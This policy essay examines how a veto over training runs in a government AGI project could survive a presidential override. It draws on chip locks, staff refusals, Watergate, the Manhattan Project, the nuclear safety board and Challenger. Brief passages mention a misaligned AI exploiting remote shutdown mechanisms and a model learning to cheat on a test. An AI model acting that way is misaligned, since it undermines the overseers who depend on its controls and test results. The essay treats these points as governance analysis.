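The key-holders would probably not be independent. A board, a judge and an auditor in Washington might all get the same warning about a rival from one intelligence agency. Giving each holder their own analysts and having them decide before learning how the others voted would help more than adding holders who rely on the same briefing. The president might also control two keys from the start, if he had replaced the board and the chip company was afraid to refuse him.

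### Custody and replacement

The government would own the project's chips, guard the building and employ engineers who could work on the hardware. *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* quotes RAND scientist Michael Vermeer as saying that shutting down a single data center could be "trivially easy", for instance by cutting the power. Keeping the machines off is much harder when the people in the building want to run them.

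Designers can put the chip and its lock in a sealed enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that an enclosure that only reveals tampering is enough to check how the chips have been used. To control future use, the enclosure should be able to disable the chip permanently before an attacker gets past the lock. A president who tried to break the lock might then destroy the chips he needed. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that very high physical security could take several years to achieve.

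Ansari thinks safeguards against governments should aim to reveal tampering, as international nuclear inspections do, because complete protection is unrealistic. That makes sense for a treaty, where another country can respond to a broken seal. In an American data center, the broken seal would prove that the president had overridden the key-holders, but the run might already have started.

He might also avoid the lock by moving the run to other chips. Today's data centers are full of chips that need no such license, and he could perhaps move the run to one of them within 14 days. A lock on only the project's own chips would delay the run by about as long as the move took to arrange, so the statute would have to require locks on every cluster large enough for a covered run, including private ones. The government would then need to have new, unlocked chips designed or made, which would be slow.

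### Being locked out in an emergency

The same lock could keep the government from acting when it needs to. With a threshold of four, a run cannot start if two holders are ill, traveling or under attack. If each holder were independently unreachable 5 percent of the time, runs would be blocked about 2 percent of the time with a threshold of four and about 23 percent with a threshold of five. A foreign enemy could make this far more likely by targeting the holders. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also warns that hostile actors or even a misaligned AI might exploit a remote shutdown mechanism to disable important machines.

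The U.S. Navy kept coded locks off its nuclear missile submarines until the late 1990s, partly out of a similar worry that a submarine cut off from its commanders might be unable to fire.

An AGI project could reduce the danger by locking only large new training runs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with a lapsed license could still do small jobs and run models the authorities had already approved, but expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. The project could get much of the benefit by running existing models on a separate group of unlocked chips, too few for a major training run.

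### Answering to voters

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that shared control can spread power, by preventing one person from acting alone, or concentrate it in everyone who holds a veto. If a run needs four of five key-holders to approve it, an auditor and a foreign government could together block one that the president, both houses of Congress and most voters wanted. Many Americans would find that hard to accept, even if they distrusted the president.

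Supporters can answer that Congress would have chosen the arrangement and could change it. But the chips check signatures, so a new law approving a run would not unlock them by itself. The designers could give the government a master key for such cases. The president would probably end up controlling that key, and his order would then be enough to unlock the chips.

A better statute would require the holders to sign once Congress has approved a specific run by name, and would let a court enforce that duty within days. A holder who still refused would be breaking the law, and the court could transfer the key to someone else if the chips were built to accept the court's order. The president could not use that procedure without an act of Congress unless he gained control of the court's key.

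## Resignation and refusal by key scientists

A president who orders a model trained needs engineers to prepare the data, start the run and repair it when machines fail, which happens often on a large cluster. If enough of them refuse, the order has no effect, even if a court would uphold it and the chips have no locks to block the run.

Refusal by key scientists stops a project only if they are hard to replace and enough of them act together. Their refusal also has to be visible, so that colleagues can join them and Congress or the public can react. They have to act before the project takes the step they object to, because running a finished model takes far fewer people than building it.

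Suppose 40 engineers in the 14-day case know how to manage the largest runs, and the project needs any 25 of them. The run stops only if at least 16 leave. An engineer who expects five colleagues to refuse has little reason to join them, because he would damage his career without stopping the run. If 16 engineers are willing to refuse and can talk to each other, they might all do it, but otherwise they might all keep working because each thinks few others would refuse.

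### Dissent at the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared a German atomic bomb. He asked to leave in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the laboratory's intelligence chief then produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove the accusation, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. The chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so the official reason was worry about his wife in Poland.

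Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, almost seven months before the first test. Nothing suggests that his departure slowed the project. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race. He left early enough to have made a difference, but he was one physicist among many, and secrecy kept his reasons from the colleagues most likely to agree with him.

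Rotblat later said that many of the scientists who stayed wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some who agreed with him feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's judgment of his former colleagues, made decades later, but people in an AI laboratory would recognize each of these motives.

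A seven-member committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried persuasion. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated June 11, proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The committee feared that a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the chances of international control. Its members included the physicist Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, who later missed the hydrogen bomb meeting.

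James Franck, the committee's chairman, took the report to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. The committee advising Stimson had already recommended using the bomb without warning. That committee's scientific panel reported on June 16 that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*).

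In the *Szilard Petition* of July 17, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues in Chicago appealed directly to Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and had rejected them. They did not threaten to stop work. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) estimates that between 65 and 150 people signed the various drafts, in a project that employed more than 100,000.

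The petition went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, military authorities stopped people from circulating the petition because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it.

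A threat to stop work would probably have come too late. The cruiser *Indianapolis* had left San Francisco with parts of the Hiroshima bomb the day before the petition's date. Chicago had also finished most of its share of the work, so the scientists who cared most about how the government used the bomb had little power left to withhold it.

### October 1973

On October 20, 1973, President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Cox was insisting that the White House obey a court order to hand over tape recordings. Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned instead of dismissing him, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Accounts differ on whether Ruckelshaus resigned or Nixon dismissed him first. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox that day.

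Richardson and Ruckelshaus had promised Congress that they would remove Cox only for cause, but Bork had made no such promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Liberals Likely to Cite Bork’s Firing of Watergate Special Prosecutor Cox*. The Senate could likewise ask an AGI project's director and chief engineer, before confirming them, to promise not to start a run the board had refused. It should also ask their deputies to make the same promise.

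The refusals did not save Cox's job, but they helped save his investigation. Princeton Alumni Weekly recounts that a public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor, and that the House soon began the impeachment process that led to Nixon's resignation. The new prosecutor took office on November 5, 16 days after Cox's dismissal. Nine days later, federal judge Gesell (1973) ruled in *Nader v. Bork* that the dismissal had been illegal, because a regulation allowed it only for "extraordinary improprieties". He did not reinstate Cox, who had not asked for his job back.

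Bork's decision to obey may have helped too. *Robert Bork's Role in the "Saturday Night Massacre"*, a Reagan White House memo in the Reagan Library, credits him with persuading other senior officials not to resign and keeping the team of prosecutors together. That White House wanted Bork on the Supreme Court, so it had reason to flatter him. But Richardson also told the Senate in 1987 that Bork had been right to carry out the order and had immediately started moving toward a new prosecutor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nation Owes Bork a ‘Substantial Debt,’ Richardson Asserts*.

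A prosecutor can resume an interrupted investigation with the same evidence, but if a third official started a training run after two others had refused, a public outcry two weeks later might come too late.

### March 2004

President George W. Bush's surveillance program bypassed the court orders that FISA required. It needed periodic renewal, and the attorney general had certified each renewal as lawful. For almost two years, John Yoo, a lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, had supplied the legal reasoning alone. When two other lawyers, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, gained access in 2003, they concluded that Yoo had described some of the program's activities inaccurately, and they could find no adequate legal basis for some of the activities.

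The authorization was due to expire on March 11, 2004. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, and James Comey, acting in his place, refused to certify a renewal. On the evening of March 10, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales and chief of staff Andrew Card went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask him to sign. By Comey's account, Ashcroft told them his legal objections and said that Comey was now the attorney general, and the two men left within five minutes.

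Bush renewed the program the next morning, and Gonzales certified it instead. In the new authorization, Bush claimed that his powers as commander in chief displaced any contrary law. Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation. At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, FBI director Robert Mueller wrote by hand that he was withdrawing the FBI from the program and would have to resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey believed that several other senior officials were also ready to resign.

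Later that morning, Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone. Comey thought Bush had not been fully aware of the department's objections, although Bush's staff had known of them for weeks. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey on fixing the legal problems. On March 17, six days after renewing the program, Bush agreed to change some activities and end others.

emptywheel's *2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013) quotes a draft report by the National Security Agency's inspector general on one of the activities that ended. The agency stopped collecting internet metadata, such as records of who emailed whom, in bulk on March 26. Officials immediately began looking for another legal basis, and the surveillance court approved one in July. The collection then resumed, but with a judge's permission. Much of the rest of the program continued without court orders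 until January 2007.

This is the best evidence that threatened resignations can change a secret program in wartime. Bush had already overridden the department's refusal, but he reversed part of that decision within a week. He could have replaced Comey, but he could not easily have replaced the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI together in an election year without Congress asking why. By resigning, the officials could have prompted those questions without revealing any secrets. They also made their threat while still in office, whereas Richardson, once he had resigned, could do nothing to stop Bork.

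Comey and Mueller had advantages that most engineers lack. They could talk to the president in person, and the program needed their agencies' cooperation. They were also lawyers refusing to call the program lawful, and judging lawfulness was their job. An engineer who considered a training run unsafe would find it harder to show that an order to start it was wrong.

### AI company employees

Employees can also use the threat of resignation against a board. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of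 the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The employees met every condition for an effective refusal. OpenAI could not have replaced them, they acted together and in public, and the board could still reverse its decision. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. The board's decision was not a safety veto, because the board had not refused a training run or cited a specific danger. But the episode shows that staff can force a board with clear legal authority to back down in less than a week.

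A national AGI project would probably attract people who want to build AGI. If the board refused a run, engineers could threaten to leave unless it changed its mind, so the president might not need to override it. If he did, he could describe the override as necessary to keep the team together.

Protests against military work have had more modest results. In 2018 thousands of Google employees demanded that the company leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Google dropped the promise in 2025, and in May 2026 it was one of eight companies that agreed to deploy AI on classified military networks. The employees had leverage over Google because they were hard to replace, but the Pentagon could find other suppliers.

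Individual resignations have even less leverage. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon, saying domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI kept working with the military. In July employees signed a letter asking for a deliberate pace of AI development. Such a letter can show how many people are worried, but a president deciding whether to start a training run would also want to know how many of them would stop work.

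Forethought suggests organizing researchers at the leading companies around individual pledges, with agreed limits on how their work is used and boycotts to enforce those limits. It thinks separate pledges would avoid antitrust problems. Nobody would have to go first if each pledge took effect only once a set number of colleagues had made the same one (16 in the example of 40 engineers).

Forethought's model is the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans helped found in 1945. It supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. The scientists were more successful in that campaign than with the wartime petition, partly because they could now speak in public and Congress had a bill to vote on.

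### What changes inside a state project

An AI researcher who resigns from a private company can usually find another job within days and explain the decision online, but one who resigns from a classified project may be unable to do either. If the state had taken over all the advanced work, losing a security clearance, as Oppenheimer did, would end a researcher's career in the field. The Nuclear Museum reports that few of the scientists who signed Szilard's petition could continue in weapons work after the war, because many could not get clearances and others still had moral objections.

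Secrecy also makes it harder for scientists to act together. Groves told workers only what their own tasks required, so many did not know they were helping to build a bomb and could not have signed a petition about it. An engineer in an AGI project might not know that the board had refused the run she was preparing, or which colleagues shared her doubts. Congress could require the project to show the board's signed decision to everyone assigned to a covered run, so that nobody could start one without knowing whether the board had approved it.

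Civilian engineers could still quit, since the Defense Production Act does not cover employment contracts. But it is a crime for federal employees to strike, and a court might treat a coordinated mass resignation as a strike. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking. The ban does not apply to contractors' employees. Soldiers have the fewest options. Two signers of Szilard's petition belonged to an army unit of technically trained soldiers and could not have resigned. A president who expected resignations or refusals could staff the most important jobs with military personnel.

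Since 2017, whistleblower law has generally protected federal employees from punishment for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. An engineer could use this protection if a statute forbade the run, but probably not if the safety board's refusal were only advice. Congress exempted the FBI and the main intelligence agencies, so the protection would not apply if it put the project in one of them. The president can also probably now dismiss members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears these employees' appeals.

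The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the harm is and when it might occur. She would consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard suits an uncertain risk better, but it would also protect many mistaken warnings, so it would work best for disclosures to people with clearances.

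In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. The case involved two men who refused to walk on a wire screen after a colleague had recently fallen through it to his death. The rule protects a worker who refuses the task himself, but it doesn't let him close the factory. An engineer who feared that a model might endanger the public would also struggle to show that this was comparable to a danger in her own workplace.

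### When AI systems do the work

Forethought argues that as AI systems replace officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order. Its main example is South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and several military commanders refused orders. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. Parliament also voted within hours to end martial law, so the commanders did not have to hold out for long.

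An AGI project would be especially exposed to this problem because automating research is one of its likely goals. Suppose AI systems take over enough of the work that a training run needs any 4 of the 40 engineers instead of 25. Stopping the run would then take 37 refusals instead of 16. A president could probably find 4 willing people even if most of the engineers thought the run was reckless.

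Figures on automated research are a poor guide to how close a laboratory is to that point. A model might write nearly all the code for a run while the project still depends on a dozen people to diagnose failures and decide what to try next. Or it might write much less code but do tasks that only a few experts could do before. The effect of a refusal depends on how many people the project could lose and still finish the run, and a company has little reason to publish that number.

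Designers could try to train the AI itself to refuse. Forethought describes proposals for "law-following" systems, which would obey the law as well as their instructions. If a statute required the board's approval, such a system might refuse to help with a run that lacked it. But the system would have to know whether the board had approved, and the president's lawyers could give it an opinion saying the statute did not apply. The project could also retrain it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how the government might react to a model that refuses its orders.

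Automation could also make an override easier to prove. Forethought notes that AI systems create records as they work and often write out their reasoning, so other AI systems can check for signs of abuse. People who obey an improper order can agree not to write anything down. Records would help investigators after the run, but they wouldn't replace an engineer who could have prevented it.

### Whether scientists have the right to refuse

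In 1945 Compton and the other members of Stimson's scientific panel wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over atomic energy and "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems it raised. A president could use the same argument against any group of engineers. The president is accountable to voters, while 16 technicians with rare skills are accountable to no one. They see the danger from the model more clearly than the president does, but they may know much less about the rival.

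Franck and colleagues also disclaimed any authority over national policy. They felt a duty to speak because they were among the few people who knew of a grave danger. This is a good argument for warning elected leaders and for refusing to take part, but it does not show that scientists should be able to stop everyone else.

The objection that staff who refuse a run are overriding elected government is much weaker when a statute forbids the run, because they are then upholding a decision of Congress. If Congress has approved the run or left the decision to the president, an engineer can still resign, but a group that organizes to make the run impossible is putting its own judgment above that of elected government. OpenAI's employees had no mandate from voters either, and staff power that can check a president can just as easily remove a cautious board.

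Open refusal is also easier to defend than pretending to obey while working slowly or introducing faults, because the president can respond to it and Congress can judge it. Neither can do so if the sabotage is hidden, and a foreign agent would sabotage the project in the same way.

### The cautious leave first

Resignations can make a project less safe if the most worried people leave. Suppose a project has 40 engineers and needs 25, and 12 of them think the next run is too dangerous. If the 12 resign one at a time, the remaining 28 can continue without delay, and the people most likely to stop the run the next time a model behaves strangely will be gone. If the 12 stay, they need to persuade only four others to refuse with them to leave the project one engineer short.

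Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the safety team that reportedly never received most of the chips it was promised, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week. Leike's warning drew a lot of attention to the problem, but neither man was still at the company to argue about the next model.

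Staying also carries risks. People who remain to prevent something worse can always find a reason to put off refusing until the next run, and their presence makes the project look safer than it is. An engineer could make such delay less likely by deciding in advance what she would refuse to do and telling a few trusted colleagues with the same clearance. If the president then ordered that step, she could threaten to resign while the project still needed her, as Mueller did, and leave only if the president went ahead.

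## What an overridable veto still achieves

Even a veto that a president can override within 14 days creates friction. A refusal may delay the proposed step, leave a written record of the danger, or force a named person to answer for the override. Managers may also never propose some steps because they expect the board to refuse them.

A rule can produce one of these effects without the others, and several federal agencies already work under such rules.

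### The duty to answer the nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose appointment process Hastings-Woodhouse would copy, can only make recommendations. Congress created it in 1988, and it reviews about 100 nuclear weapons and waste facilities. Its influence comes from the energy secretary's duty to reply, which Department of Energy's *Interface with the DNFSB* and Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy’s Final Decision* (2021) set out:

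1. The board publishes a recommendation.
2. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part.
3. If he rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise it.
4. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision. He must normally publish it with his reasons and send both to committees in each house of Congress.

The secretary can therefore refuse, but he has to sign reasons that other people can check. He does not have to wait before acting. In February 2020 the board warned that proposed changes to the department's main nuclear safety rule would weaken it. The department accepted only part of the recommendation in June and published the final rule in October. The board reaffirmed its advice the following June, and a new secretary, Jennifer Granholm, accepted it in September 2021, but she wrote that the rule gave adequate protection and would not promise to change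 it.

The board got a detailed record and a plan with 17 milestones, but the rule took effect without its agreement. If Congress copied this procedure for an AGI project, the president could start the run on day 14 and not explain his decision until day 45. The procedure would delay the run only if the law also barred him from starting it before he had published his reply.

The record can still be useful after a rejection. In 2019 the department rejected a recommendation about facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The board later required the department to report every year on its safety improvements there, so officials who had refused the advice still had to explain what they were doing instead.

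The report due in April 2026 did not arrive. The board had shrunk to two members in January 2025 and to one that October. In *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), GAO had warned that a single member could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. In *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the Arms Control Association notes that the White House has not nominated enough members to fill the board. A president can therefore avoid having to answer recommendations by leaving the board without enough members to issue them.

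In a July report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight requests for access that the Department of Energy had explicitly denied in six months, and called its access problems the most significant in its history. The board could not review the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas. Department officials answered that some of the material was for internal use or concerned facilities outside the board's remit. The department also says it gave the board more than 3,000 documents in the year to September 2025 (Department of Energy, 2026), but most of the denials came later. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in late November that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

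Congress knows about the denials partly because the law requires the board to report them every six months, and the one remaining member could still make those reports. But in July the board suspended publication of many routine safety reports, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026).

### Six signatures on an exemption

The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to approve projects that are likely to jeopardize the survival of a protected species. A committee of senior officials, often called the God Squad, can grant an exemption. To do so, it must ordinarily find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other options, and that it matters to a region or the nation. Before 2026 the committee had granted only two exemptions, in 1979 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption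 of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

The act also has a shorter route, under which the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security. Nobody had used it until March 13, 2026, when Hegseth sent the committee's chairman such a finding during the war with Iran. The finding applied to all oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico covered by the government's existing wildlife reviews. The committee approved the exemption unanimously 18 days later. The main species at risk is the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf and numbers about 50.

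Hegseth argued that environmental lawsuits threatened to halt production. According to Harvard's environmental law program, EELP, he acknowledged that drilling faced no halt at the time and said he wanted to remove the threat before it materialized. In CBS News' *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*, the law professor Patrick Parenteau dismissed the security claim because companies had kept finding and extracting oil despite the lawsuits. A president could make Hegseth's argument about an AGI board that had not yet refused anything.

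The government overrode the law openly. It streamed the meeting, and the order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), includes reasons, six officials' names and instructions for challenging it in court. The order also keeps protective measures that were already part of the drilling program. Several groups have sued. But the exemption also ended an existing lawsuit. In June a judge dismissed a challenge to the government's 2025 wildlife analysis because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026).

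The signatures make it less clear who was responsible. The committee concluded that its usual tests did not apply once Hegseth had made his finding, so six officials signed a decision they could not refuse by their own reading of the law. Each could claim to be only following the statute. Requiring the president himself to sign a written finding would avoid this problem.

### Proposals that nobody makes

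The committee may have been inactive for so long because few agencies wanted public responsibility for an extinction, but also because they rarely needed an exemption. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Unprecedented God Squad Meeting Could Push Gulf Species Toward Extinction* cites an analysis by the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife of more than 88,000 reviews under the act from 2008 to 2015. Only two reviews concluded that a project would jeopardize a species, and neither finding halted a project.

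The article treats these figures as evidence that the act almost never blocks development. The totals are also consistent with agencies dropping or redesigning their worst projects before the formal review.

If an AGI project's safety board refused nothing in three years, an observer could not tell from that record alone whether it had deterred every reckless proposal or approved several. The project could keep early drafts of its training plans so that an auditor could see whether managers had made a training run smaller or added tests before submitting it to the board.

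Deterrence also depends on how likely managers think an override is. If the president overrides the board's refusal of one large run, the managers planning the next one have less reason to redesign it. The Congressional Research Service similarly asks whether other industries might cite the Gulf exemption when they want their own.

### Dissent below the board

A board can also approve a step that some staff consider dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for such disagreements, called a differing professional opinion, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends it as a model. A three-person panel, ideally of experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection. A surrogate can present it so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this to a channel that merely passes complaints upward,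 because somebody has to resolve the technical question.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. The reactors kept running throughout. He received a reasoned answer through the procedure, and his objection became public after someone leaked it to the press.

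A year-long review would not affect a training run that starts in two weeks. It could still help with a recurring problem, such as a test that several engineers think a model has learned to cheat on. For an urgent objection, the panel would need to report to the board before the vote, and the board would need to attach the objection to its decision.

### Whether politics or law restrains presidents

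Legal scholars disagree about why a president would care about records and signatures. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law does little to restrain modern presidents, because Congress and the courts know too little and act too slowly, especially in an emergency, and many statutes leave the executive wide discretion. They argue that politics instead restrains presidents, who need votes, public support and the cooperation of other politicians. A well-intentioned president therefore has a reason to accept constraints, such as an independent review, to show people who distrust him that he is acting in good faith.

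If they are right, the board's reputation matters more than its legal powers. A president might follow a purely advisory board because its approval reassured the public, and ignore a statutory one if voters did not care.

Jack Goldsmith, one of the Justice Department lawyers who objected to Bush's surveillance program, gives law much more credit. He argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that after the attacks of September 11, courts, inspectors general, government lawyers, reporters and advocacy groups together forced changes in detention, interrogation and surveillance. They made one another more effective, since a leak could lead to a lawsuit, which could produce documents that prompted new questions from Congress and the press. All of them could use a board's written refusal.

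The two accounts overlap, since voters are often angry with a president for seeming to break the law. In the March 2004 dispute, the lawyers' legal objection gave them a reason to resign, and the coming election made their resignations dangerous to Bush.

A classified AGI project is a hard case for both theories. Secrecy keeps voters from reacting, and the checks Goldsmith describes took years to change Bush's policies. Within 14 days, either restraint works mainly through what the president expects to happen later. If he believes that reaching AGI first will make the later questions unimportant, neither will restrain him much.

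### How many unsafe steps still go ahead

A simple model shows what a board could achieve through refusals alone, leaving aside the other kinds of friction. Suppose managers propose 100 unsafe steps, the board refuses 80 of them, and the president overrides 70 percent of those refusals. Then 76 steps still go ahead: the 20 that the board missed and the 56 that the president pushed through.

If the board catches a share c of unsafe steps and the president overrides a share o of its refusals, the share of unsafe steps that go ahead is 1 − c(1 − o). Here that is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.76.

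The board might also make managers less careful, because those who expect it to catch their mistakes may submit plans they would otherwise have rejected. If 76 percent of unsafe proposals get past the board and their number rises from 100 to 132, about 100 go ahead, the same as with no board. The benefit therefore disappears once the increase reaches about 32 percent (1/0.76 − 1).

| Unsafe steps caught | Refusals overridden | Unsafe steps that go ahead | Increase in unsafe proposals that cancels the benefit |
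|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 76% | 32% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% | 37% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 95% | 96% | 4% |

With these numbers, reducing overrides helps more than improving the board's catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 80 to 90 percent stops three more steps in every hundred, while cutting the override rate from 70 to 50 percent stops 16 more. If the president overrides almost every refusal, a slight loss of care elsewhere makes the project more dangerous than it would be without a board.

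The percentages are assumptions, and the model is simplified. It treats all unsafe steps as equally dangerous, but a president is most likely to override the board for the largest and most ambitious runs. Suppose that 10 of the 100 steps are each ten times as dangerous as each of the others. If the board refuses 80 percent of each kind, and the president overrides 56 of those 80 refusals, including all 8 for the more dangerous steps, the board stops 24 of the less dangerous steps. That is 24 percent of the unsafe steps but only about 13 percent of the total danger.

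The model also leaves out safe steps that the board wrongly refuses and any improvements that managers make to a step before the president overrides the refusal. If the prospect of refusal deterred managers from submitting 20 of the 100 unsafe proposals, about 61 would go ahead instead of 76.

False reassurance can spread beyond the managers. Members of Congress may ask fewer questions about a project that has a safety board, and engineers may assume that somebody else has checked the model. This is most dangerous when the overrides are secret, because people keep relying on refusals that no longer have effect. Disclosure rules would reduce the problem, and so would publishing how many refusals the board issues each year and how many the president overrides.

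### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest at any previous launch, and the forecast was far colder.

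NASA officials on the conference call challenged the engineers' data, and one said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch. He also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for a break, which lasted about half an hour. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' support. NASA asked for the new advice in writing, and a Thiokol vice president signed it after the company's senior representative at the launch site declined to. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

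Documenting the engineers' objection and having a named manager approve the launch did not prevent it. The presidential commission found that the officials with final authority over the launch had never heard about the dispute. In an AGI project, the board's refusal should therefore go directly to the president, in the board's own words. If the board reverses itself under pressure, the president should also see the original refusal and the names of those who changed their votes.

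The record did help later crews. The commission learned of the objection within two weeks, and NASA redesigned the joints before it flew another shuttle in September 1988. But investigators could learn from the accident because it destroyed one spacecraft and left NASA and the government intact.

A record is worth much less when a mistake could be irreversible on a far larger scale. Suppose each unsafe step that goes ahead has a 1 percent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, and managers propose ten. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 percent without a board and about 7.3 percent with the board in the original example. That reduction is valuable, but it comes entirely from the steps the board stops. Blaming the president afterward would not undo the harm, so requiring his signature could prevent a catastrophe only if it made him hesitate before signing.

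### Time lost to a rival

Delay can also help a rival. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and the president overrides five refusals, each of which delays the project by three weeks. The project loses 15 weeks, more than half its lead, and still takes all five of the refused steps. If the rival is less careful, those refusals might leave the world in greater danger.

How bad a delay would be depends on whether the government has judged the rival's progress correctly and on how the project uses the time. Three weeks of tests might reveal a fault that would have taken months to repair later, but the project would probably learn nothing from waiting three weeks for a signature.

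The objection applies much more to delay than to the other kinds of friction. The president can read a two-page refusal, write his reasons and sign the override in an afternoon. If Congress worries about losing a race, it can keep the mandatory wait short and still require the refusal, the reasons and the signature. A president who says he cannot spare an afternoon would be objecting to the accountability, because an afternoon would make no difference to the race.
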